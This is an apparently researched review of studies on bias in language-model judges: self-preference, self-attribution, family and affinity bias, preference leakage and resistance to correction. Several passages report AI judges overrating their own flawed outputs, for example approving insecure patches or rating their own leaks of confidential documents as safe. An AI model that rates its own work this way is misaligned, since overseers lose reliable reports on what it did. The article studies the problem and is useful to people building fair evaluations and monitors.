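For the style test, another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both answers in each pair in either an "attractive" or a humorous style. With the attractive style, the DBG score of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. With the humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 8.4 to 5.9. The wording seems to matter, but the test can't show why, because a new style makes an answer both harder to recognise and less familiar. A strong rewriter may also improve the weaker answer, which would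 bring the panel's verdicts closer to 50% and so reduce the score of a judge that was choosing at random.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. When judging each other's answers and their own, these models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers had trained on different data. Shared training data should make the two models' answers more alike, and so both more familiar to the other model and harder for it to distinguish from its own. This result is therefore also consistent with both the familiarity and self-recognition explanations.

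#### Swapping two words

A much smaller change can also affect a judge. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) used multiple-choice questions about long texts, and each model answered with an option and a short reason. They looked at comparisons in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right. Another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Thirty annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no difference in quality.

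The judges became better at rejecting their own wrong answers, and slightly worse at recognising their own answers. These are the results for four of them:

| Judge | Rejected its own wrong answer, before | After | Recognised its own answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
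| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Mahbub and Feng read their results as support for self-recognition. Among the wrong answers of their five main judges, recognition and preference correlated at 0.63. The synonyms also changed a judge's verdicts more when the altered answer was its own than when it was judging two other models' answers.

The table fits that reading less well. Mistral-Small improved the most, but it had identified its own answer only 8% of the time, so hiding the author can hardly explain the improvement. Familiarity explains it more easily. A model's own text consists largely of words to which it assigns high probability, so swapping in a synonym usually makes the text less predictable to that model. The same swap has less effect in another model's text. Methods for detecting machine-written text rely on this difference.

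A test on code supports the same conclusion. Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle faulty programs by Llama-3.3-70B without changing what they did. When the alternative was a correct program by GPT-3.5, Llama chose the correct program 22.7% of the time before the restyling and 54.5% after it. It recognised its own program about 14% of the time in both cases. The sample is small, since 22.7% and 54.5% match 5 and 12 out of 22 comparisons.

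#### When the wording is the same

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's correct answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. This should have eliminated any bias based on wording, but the judges recognised their own answers and preferred their own wrong answers more often than before. Their explanation is that, with no difference in style to go by, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with and identifies it as its own. Paraphrasing may also have weakened the competitors' answers, and the paper reports a human check of quality only for the synonyms.

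To test whether a judge's own wording matters more than agreement with its answer, the researchers then paired the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the competitor, and the competitor's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges now chose the correct option more often, even though they had picked the other one when answering the question. In some cases, the wording or something else about their own reasons outweighed their earlier answer. Strong models may simply write better reasons, especially for a correct option. To exclude that, the researchers would need to test reasons of similar quality from a third model.

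These experiments track changes in verdicts, so the uncertainty about hard questions that Roytburg and colleagues measured affects them less than it affects raw rates of self-preference.

### Tests from 2026

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on nine open models, using their ratio of wrong approvals, where 1 means no self-preference. To control for familiarity, they compared only outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple writing instructions. The judges therefore favoured their own code even when other models' programs were also highly predictable. But outputs within that quarter could still differ in predictability, and the margin of error for the code ratio runs from 1.10 to 2.61.

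They also asked each judge whether it had written each output. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own programs that it said it had written and 0.72 for those it said it had not. The gap was smaller on the medical conversations, at 1.01 and 0.78, and there was no clear gap on the writing instructions.

Of these results, the one for code best fits an explanation based on self-recognition. But a judge may both claim a faulty program as its own and pass it because the program looks right. Pombal and colleagues divided only the judge's own programs by whether the judge claimed them, and compared both groups with all programs by other families. A better comparison would be with other models' faulty programs that the judge wrongly claimed. If the judge passed those as often as the faulty programs it correctly claimed, that would suggest that actual authorship has no additional effect.

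#### Reacting to a text without identifying it

Some of the conflict may come from treating recognition as a single ability. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain a model was about the next word while it read a text. Each of five chat models was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's answers to the same 20 prompts. The effect was absent in the smallest models tested and in the version of Llama-3.1-70B that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Part of the effect came from an internal signal that tracks how surprising each new word is. Strengthening that signal made the model more uncertain.

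The researchers also asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone else had supplied the first words of its response. It often answered correctly, but it used a different method, comparing the response with what it had been about to generate. The researchers could reverse its answer by altering its internal representation of the user's question, and this reversal did not depend on the surprise signal.

A model can therefore react to its own text even when it cannot report that it wrote it. G. and Lindsey suggest this may reconcile the work on perplexity with an earlier finding that perplexity barely predicts which texts a model claims as its own. It would also explain how a judge like Mistral-Small could respond to a change in its own wording while failing to identify its own answers. But G. and Lindsey did not ask the models to judge quality, and the models they used were far less capable than today's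 best models.

#### Hidden and visible names

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising physicians, then each ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges placed the same answer. All eight favoured themselves, by between 0.32 places (Qwen3.8-27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Removing the scoring criteria made no clear difference.

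On 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers with the authors' names attached. If self-preference came from partly recognising their own answers, the names should have strengthened it, but it fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Ansari and colleagues conclude that the judges respond more to style, formatting or ways of reasoning than to who wrote the answers. That is plausible, though a judge that sees its own name may also correct for favouritism, which would hide an effect of recognition. Names do affect verdicts in some other settings, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* points out that familiarity can't explain why a label would change the score of an identical text.

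The 1.22 places also reflect medical opinion as well as familiarity. A model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it in its own answer and rank answers that recommend it higher. The other seven judges may disagree, and the study does not yet include physicians' ratings that could show who is right. To separate medical opinion from wording, another model could rewrite all eight answers in a single style before the judges rank them again. Any remaining advantage would come mostly from what the answers recommend.

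## When the judge is led to think the work is its own

A model with self-attribution bias rates the same item higher when the context implies that the model wrote it. This bias depends on apparent authorship, unlike a preference for familiar text. Suppose a judge gives the faulty leap-year function 4 out of 10 when it is presented as a stranger's code and 7 when it is presented as the judge's own. A shared mistake, familiar wording or the difficulty of the case can't explain the three extra points, because those are the same both times.

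An experimenter can say in the prompt who wrote the work or let the structure of the conversation imply it. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. If a piece of code appears in one of the model's turns, its placement implies that the model wrote it.

### A task without a writing style

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues, tests how stated authorship affects judges when the items contain none of the models' own writing. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received a list of 200 ready-made story elements, each a single sentence about an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for one story and did this 30 times, producing 300 selections in total. A judge could not recognise its own selections by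 their wording. The selections still reflected each model's taste, since a simple classifier traced 50.7% of them to the right model, compared with 10% for guessing.

All ten models then rated every selection from 1 to 7 on four criteria: originality, coherence, how much the elements depend on each other, and whether they add up to a story worth telling. When the selections had no labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, while Qwen3.6-35B rated its own 0.90 points lower. But nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high marks, so Kimi's gap may not be favouritism.

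After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the researchers found that judges gave their own selections an average advantage of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 points when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything similar marks. A judge that marks this way will seem to favour itself if the other judges give its selections low marks. But some judges probably did favour their own selections, while others did the opposite. When the analysis let the effect differ between judges, its standard deviation across all ten was 0.41 points.

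For the test with labels, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of selections for each judge. One selection in each pair was the judge's own, the other came from another model, and the judge had rated the two almost equally without labels. The judge now rated each selection again, by itself, sometimes with the label "your own selection" and sometimes with the label "another language model". Half of the labels were false. These were the average scores:

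| Who made the selection | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. The real author made no measurable difference. The label's effect was largest for how much the elements depend on each other (0.57 points) and for originality (0.53), and smaller for whether the story was worth telling (0.32) and for coherence (0.29).

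Six of the ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled "own", and lower when it was labelled "other", than when it had no label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "own" work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" work. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but more under "other". On average across the ten judges, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the "other" label took away about 0.28, so roughly two thirds of the gap between the labels came from marking down other models' work.

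This split is less certain than the total. Unlike the unlabelled prompt, the prompt with the "own" label also said that the elements had seemed the most useful for a story, which could have changed the scores by itself. Only the "other" label mentions a language model, so part of the penalty may be a reaction to machine-made work in general. A label such as "someone else's selection" would help to separate that reaction from a penalty for work that isn't the judge's own.

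Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written and another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. The label therefore does not make judges more generous on every criterion. Perhaps judges rated the proposals less feasible because they rated them more novel and assumed that novel ideas are harder to carry out.

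The experiments show that a label can change a judge's score. Because neither task has a ground truth, the experiments can't show which of the two scores was closer to the work's real quality.

### Names and reputations

A label can also name a particular model, but it then conveys that model's reputation as well as a claim about authorship. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for each of ten titles. The three models then judged all 30 posts without labels, with true labels and with false ones.

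Posts generally did better when labelled "Claude" and worse when labelled "Gemini", whichever model had written them. Gemini gave its own posts 45.3% of its votes when they had no label, but only 11.3% when they were labelled with its name. Claude gave its own posts 46.7% of its votes when they had no label, 60% when they were labelled "Claude" and 18.5% when they were labelled "Gemini". Labels shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points but ratings on separate criteria by at most 12.

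Ten titles are too few for precise estimates. Still, Gemini was harsh towards posts labelled "Gemini", whereas self-attribution bias would have made it lenient. A named label therefore evidently has some effect other than leading a judge to think the work is its own.

A model may not connect its name with itself. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of two models. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" in 98% of its matches. Through the programming interface, the figure was 53%, close to chance. The website gives the model an instruction identifying it as ChatGPT, which the interface omits. Adding such an instruction in the interface raised the figure to 94%, while one identifying the model as Gemini lowered it to 0.2%.

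Experimenters usually run judges through programming interfaces, where a judge may not connect the label "written by GPT" to itself. The label "your own selection" avoids this problem.

### Work in the model's own turn

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, concentrated on implied authorship. They had ten models, among them GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate items in three arrangements:

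- In the baseline, the user presents the item in a new conversation.
- In the previous-turn arrangement, the item stands in an earlier turn of the model's own, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn arrangement, the model writes the item and rates it within a single reply.

In one of the tasks, the models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The benchmark's tests provided the ground truth about which patches worked.

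The researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose two passing patches get ratings of 7 and 9, and two failing ones get 3 and 5. Every passing patch is rated above every failing one, so the AUROC is 1. If the judge adds a point to every rating, the AUROC stays at 1, and a developer can compensate by raising the pass mark. But if only the failing patch with a 5 rises to 8, it is now rated above the passing patch with a 7. One of the four comparisons is wrong, so the AUROC falls to 0.75, and no pass mark can separate the two groups.

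The real ratings changed in this second way. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in one of GPT-5's earlier turns, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. In the same-reply case, a failing patch outranked a passing one in about 11 of 100 comparisons, up from 1 in a new conversation. Ratings rose more for failing patches, where leniency does the most harm, than for passing ones.

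GPT-5 recognised these faulty patches almost perfectly in a new conversation, so neither inability nor a shared blind spot can explain the drop. However, its baseline of 0.99 is unusually high. Seeing the work as its own might cause a larger or smaller drop in a reviewer that misses more errors in a new conversation.

In one setting, models were also five times as likely to approve a patch with a known security flaw when the conversation implied that they had written it. Individual ratings sometimes reversed. In a simulated office task, Claude Opus 4 rated some disclosures of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared to be its own action. Ratings also reversed in the other direction, but five to ten times less often.

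#### Whose work it really was

Putting an item in the judge's own turn usually has a much weaker effect if another model produced it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across pairs of models, ratings rose most when a model rated its own patch. If the prompt format had a general effect, for example because the baseline had a harsher tone, ratings should have risen for other models' patches too.

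This pattern has exceptions. Risk ratings of computer actions shifted noticeably even though none of the models had generated the actions. Three of the ten models became more lenient on average when essays they had not written appeared to be their own, and seven became stricter. Gemma-3-27B changed the most, rating the essays 2.42 points more harmful.

It is unclear why the real author matters. The model may detect that it would not have produced the words in its turn, as Llama-3.1-70B sometimes did in G. and Lindsey's experiments. Or it may find the reasoning behind a patch convincing a second time, because that reasoning remains in the conversation. But the bias also appeared when the researchers had removed the reasoning, so its presence can't be the whole explanation.

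The difference matters because developers often test a reviewer before using it by having it rate a fixed set of examples from other sources. In this study, such a test would have given an AUROC of 0.99 in the previous-turn and same-turn arrangements, and the developer would have expected the same on the model's own patches.

Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security risk of patches, and the bias did not consistently decline with more reasoning. Moving the work to a new conversation, as fresh-context code review does, removes the cue that the judge wrote it.

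### Why stated authorship seems to matter in only one study

Khullar and colleagues also tried explicit labels. They presented insecure patches in the user's turn and told the model that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who had. Each model's average ratings under the three prompts were typically within half a point of each other on a 0-to-10 scale. The researchers concluded that stating the author does not reliably produce the bias, whereas Chae and colleagues found that a label alone was enough to produce it.

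The measured effects conflict less than the conclusions do. The label shifted scores by 0.43 points for story elements, or 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale, and by 0.20 points for research proposals, or 2% of the range of a 1-to-10 scale. The half-point spread that Khullar and colleagues considered small is 5% of the range of a 0-to-10 scale, so an effect of the size found for the proposals would fit easily within it. Khullar and colleagues were comparing labels with the much larger effect of the model's own turn, while Chae and colleagues were testing whether the effect of a label differed from zero and had thousands of ratings, enough to detect a small one.

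Some real disagreement may remain, because all ten judges of the story elements moved in the same direction. The tasks could explain it, since nobody can prove that a selection of story elements deserves a 4 rather than a 5, so a label can easily change the score, while a plain security flaw leaves less room for opinion. The small effect on coherence fits this explanation, because a judge can look for contradictions. The similarly small effect on whether a story is worth telling fits less well, because that is largely a matter of taste.

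The wording also differed. The prompt for story elements described the selection as a choice the model had made earlier for a particular purpose. The prompts for code asked the model to rate its own action or another model's, and that wording may be easier to ignore. The story judges were also newer (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 instead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1). To find out which difference matters, someone would have to test the same models on both kinds of item, with the same labels, placing the items in the user's turn and in the model's own turn.

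Other information about authors can leave scores almost unchanged. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-VL gave research papers an average score of 7.43 without author information, 7.44 when the authors seemed prestigious and 7.38 when they did not. But these labels concerned people's status and did not suggest that the model had written the paper.

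### Do models resist correction?

A model that overrates its own work might also fail to correct it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, and then let the model continue. The simplest errors were statements such as that 1 + 1 is 3. Others were faulty steps in longer maths solutions. Tsui calls the difference between the two cases the "self-correction blind spot":

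blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On the simple questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error came from the user, but only 42.7% when the error was in its own reply, a blind spot of 57%. Across 14 openly available models that do not reason at length before answering, the average blind spot over all tasks was 64.5%.

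Nobody asked the models to check anything, so this was not a review. The obvious next step for a model that has finished an answer is to stop, whereas it would be expected to reply to a user's false statement. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so much of the failure comes from not starting to check. Tsui attributes this to training data, which typically includes hardly any example answers in which the writer notices and corrects a mistake. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot or none.

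The position of the error also has its own effect. Tsui found an internal signal that differs depending on whether the error is in the model's turn or the user's. With that signal shifted towards the user's side, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 25.8% of maths problems despite an error in its own reply, up from 1.9%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. Tsui claims only that position matters, because the design can't separate authorship from position.

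The researcher had planted these errors. When three small models saw their own real mistakes in a user's message, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share the models were capable of catching. Many of the rest were probably beyond the models' ability, and moving such mistakes into a user's message would not help.

#### When someone else objects

When a reviewer objects, the model no longer has to find the error alone. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The model then received advice supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy, and could change its answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or gave no information.

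Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when the researchers had hidden it. Seeing the answer gave the model no new evidence about the city. When the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model, the gap disappeared: Gemma changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The statement about authorship did matter in this experiment, perhaps because the conversation otherwise implied that the answer was Gemma's own.

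Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer was partly useful, because it offset some of its overreaction to contrary advice. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. After such advice, Gemma abandoned its first answer in 85.0% of cases when the answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. Its final confidence in that answer was, on average, far too low when the answer was hidden and only slightly too high when it was visible.

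Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models reject corrections to their own writing that are known to be right. Four mid-tier models wrote texts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. A program identified drafts that broke a rule and confirmed that a small edit would fix the problem without breaking another rule. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation.

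Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the correct edits, and outside models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the study found no sign that models defend their own drafts. An earlier pilot with two of the models indicated authorship only by a label, which described each draft as "a draft you wrote" or as another model's. The two models accepted 44.3% of the edits to drafts labeled as their own and 43.5% of the edits to drafts labeled as another model's, though the pilot included just 11 drafts.

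Guey and Bougault say that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The interval allows for only a little reluctance, but a larger problem than sample size is that the outside judges differed greatly in strictness. They rejected 8.8% of the edits to GPT-4o-mini's drafts and 43.6% of the edits to Llama-3.3-70B's, while the author models' rejection rates ranged from 13.7% to 17.5%. An author model that is reluctant to accept edits can therefore seem open to them when it is compared with a strict outside judge. Having the same model judge the edit in a new conversation would avoid this problem.

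When authors rejected a correct edit, they nearly always said that it was inadequate or would damage something else. In one case, the edit added a required name but spoiled the rhyme of a limerick. Only one of the 39 rejections was based simply on preferring the original. A model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its decision. However, some of these objections may have been sound, because the program checked only the formal rules.

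The results of Tsui and of Guey and Bougault are compatible, because noticing an error is a different task from accepting a correction. A model may leave a mistake in its own reply uncorrected and still accept the correction once someone proposes it. Guey and Bougault also used rules that were easy to check, and did not test whether models are equally willing to accept criticism of their own arguments or program designs. Their experiment also does not show how the strongest models behave, because those models broke too few of the rules to be useful in it.

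## Favour toward related models and machine-written text

Using a judge model that didn't write the work guards against self-preference better than starting a new conversation with the model that did. Leaderboards with a model judge often leave the judge out of the ranking for this reason. Goel and colleagues point out that excluding the judge only works if it treats all other models alike.

Two different models can be close in several ways. They may belong to one family, like GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B. They may behave alike and make the same mistakes without a known common origin. One may have learned from text that the other wrote. Any two language models may also both favour machine-written text, which matters when they judge it against a person's work. Outsiders can usually tell only whether two models belong to the same family.

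### Similar behaviour

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult problems in 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and, with CAPA, its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

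Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Much of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models deserve high marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. Partial correlations, which show how strongly marks and similarity are related once the evaluated model's accuracy is held fixed, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were significant for all nine judges. They were at least 0.60 for the five judges with up to 27 billion parameters and at most 0.45 for the four larger ones.

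In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If Qwen2.5-7B's free-text answers were no better than its multiple-choice ones, at least 30 of every 71 that Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct were wrong.

Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", a term from research on recruiters who prefer candidates with skills like their own. The name suggests a liking for similar models, but shared mistakes are enough to produce the result. Suppose a judge knows the right answer to 80 of 100 four-option questions and accepts only answers that match its own. It marks two generators that are each right on 60 questions. One often makes the judge's mistakes, and the other errs independently of the judge:

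| | Similar generator | Independent generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 56 | 48 |
| Right but rejected | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong but accepted | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong and rejected | 28 | 37 |
| Score from the judge | 68 | 51 |

The similar generator gets 17 points more for equally good work, even though authorship plays no part in the judge's scoring. The score such a judge gives is the rate at which its answers match the generator's. CAPA is calculated from the same rate, and here it would be 0.35 for the similar generator and 0.01 for the other. Among equally accurate generators, the score and CAPA must rise together. The link is looser for real judges, which read the answers and may notice a flaw. But the leaderboard analysis by Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with judges that did not read the answers.

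A stricter test of whether a judge favours similar models would use only questions the judge answers correctly. If the judge still accepted more wrong answers from similar models than from others, shared mistakes would be a poor explanation for the difference. Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown what causes the higher marks.

### Models from one family

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by having judges from four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) each assess every pairing of those families. With 194 open-ended prompts and both orders of each pair, this gave 9,312 judgments. They measured a judge's support for a family as the share of comparisons that family won, counting a verdict that changed when the order was reversed as half a win for each side.

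The obvious way to look for bias is to ask whether a judge supports its own family more than the others. By that measure Qwen's bias was 16.0 percentage points and Yi's was −0.4. But the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst, so the measure mostly reflects quality. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the candidate fixed and compared the judges:

| Candidate | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
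|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) All four families did better with their own judge, by 6.7 points on average. This slightly overstates how much a single judge favours its own family. Each point given to one family is taken from another, so the other judges' support for their own related models lowers the third column. Compared with an even split, a judge gave its own family about 5 extra points.

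Differences in quality do not seem to explain the family effect. In 248 comparisons, two people who did not know the models' names agreed on a verdict, and adding these verdicts to the analysis left the effect almost unchanged. The human verdicts are a rough guide, since the two people agreed on only 266 of 400 items. The size of the effect also depends on the panel of judges, falling to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge.

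Position bias may hide some of the preference, because 55.4% of pairs got a different verdict when the order was reversed, and those pairs count as neutral. Among pairs with a stable verdict, the difference was 21.1 points. That figure is probably too high for the panel as a whole, since steadier judges are over-represented in the stable pairs.

#### Human ratings as the measure of quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then rate all the answers. Three trained annotators also rated each answer on criteria such as completeness and factual correctness. The researchers fitted an equation of this form, along with an adjustment for each criterion:

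judge's score = judge's usual level + b × human score + own-answer bonus + family bonus

The factor b measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings. If people rate two answers equally, the judge should give them the same score unless one gets a bonus.

GPT and Claude judges gave a bonus to related models, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small, at around 0.02 for a judge's own answers, but average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and the maximum of 1. A bonus of 0.02 was about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could decide which of them ranked first.

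The equation has no term for how much all judges favour a given model, a weakness the crossed design avoids. If GPT and Claude models write better answers than the human ratings indicate, every judge will score them higher than the equation predicts, and the excess a GPT judge gives to GPT models will look like a family bonus. The bonuses remained when scores from an unrelated family of models replaced the human ratings, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Controlling for answer length did not change the results either.

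#### Relatives' failures in code and medicine

Pombal and colleagues also calculated their ratio of wrong approvals for output from models related to the judge. On simple writing instructions, the ratio was close to 1, the neutral value, for most judges. On programming problems, it was 1.2 for Llama 4 Maverick, 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 9.0 for gpt-oss-120B and 11.9 for GPT-5. On medical conversations, GPT-5 was again lenient with its related model (1.37), but Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its related model (0.72).

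These figures are not adjusted for how hard the faults are to find, and this appears to matter. GPT-5's only relative in the study, gpt-oss-120B, was more lenient with GPT-5's failed programs (9.0) than with its own (6.0). A preference for its own work should produce the opposite order, but subtler bugs in GPT-5's programs would explain the result.

A majority vote of five judges from five families, including GPT-5, passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models. A majority requires three votes, so each time a GPT-5 failure passed, at least two judges from other companies must have missed the bug, though they had no family tie to GPT-5 that might make them lenient.

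#### A parallel with images

Models that judge image captions show a similar pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models describe 4,500 images and score their own and each other's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each writer's average score, all 12 favoured their own captions. Models in some families also favoured each other's captions. LLaVA-1.5, for example, favoured those by other LLaVA models. Koyama and colleagues suspect that reused components and overlapping training data are responsible. Their adjustment expresses each preference relative to the spread of scores, so it doesn't show how many points a related model gains.

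### Training on a judge's output

Developers often train a small model, the student, on answers written by a stronger one, the teacher. If the teacher later judges the student, it may reward habits that the student learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage* and distinguished three relations between the judge and the teacher: they can be the same model, one can be a further-trained version of the other or have been trained on its output, or they can belong to the same family.

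Their main experiment used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged students of different teachers against each other on two chatbot benchmarks.

For each student, the researchers took the win rate that its own teacher gave it and the win rate that the rival's teacher gave it. They then calculated

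(own teacher's win rate − average of the two) / average of the two

The preference leakage score is the mean of this value for the two competing students. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge, and in 40% when Gemini is the judge. The average is 50%, so the value for GPT-4o's student is 10/50, or 20%. If there are no ties, the value for Gemini's student is also 20%, and so is the score. When the students are evenly matched, the score is roughly the gap in percentage points between the win rates from the two judges.

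For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how the judges were related to the teachers:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself been trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, distant versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

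In the second row, the judge's answers trained one student, whose answers then trained another. The advantage barely shrank with this extra step. It also grew with the share of the training data that came from the teacher, with no threshold below which it disappeared. The training method also affected the score, which was 5.2% when the teachers only indicated which of two answers they preferred, instead of writing answers for the student to imitate.

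Models from different companies did not always have different preferences. When students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were compared, the score was −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen. The two teachers may write alike or favour similar qualities in text. Either way, a developer who replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 as judge might keep much of the advantage that GPT-4o's students have over Gemini's.

The judges favoured their students even though they could identify the students' answers only about as well as by guessing. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style while keeping the meaning, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Style therefore explains part of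 the effect, and the rest may come from the answers' content.

A high score means that two judges disagree in favour of their own students, but without ground truth it can't show which judge is wrong. If GPT-4o favours detailed answers and Gemini favours short ones, each model's students will learn its preference and later score higher when it judges them. The effect was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems, and larger on writing and programming. Companies seldom disclose what they trained on, so developers and other outsiders may not know that a judge is scoring its own student.

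### Machine-written text in general

Model judges may also favour machine-written text regardless of which model wrote it. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, tested this with advertisements for 109 products. GPT-4 reduced each human-written advertisement to a plain list of features, and a model wrote a new advertisement from the list. Other models saw both versions and had to recommend one product to a client. Both texts described the same product, so neither choice was better. Research assistants also chose between such pairs, without knowing which text was machine-written.

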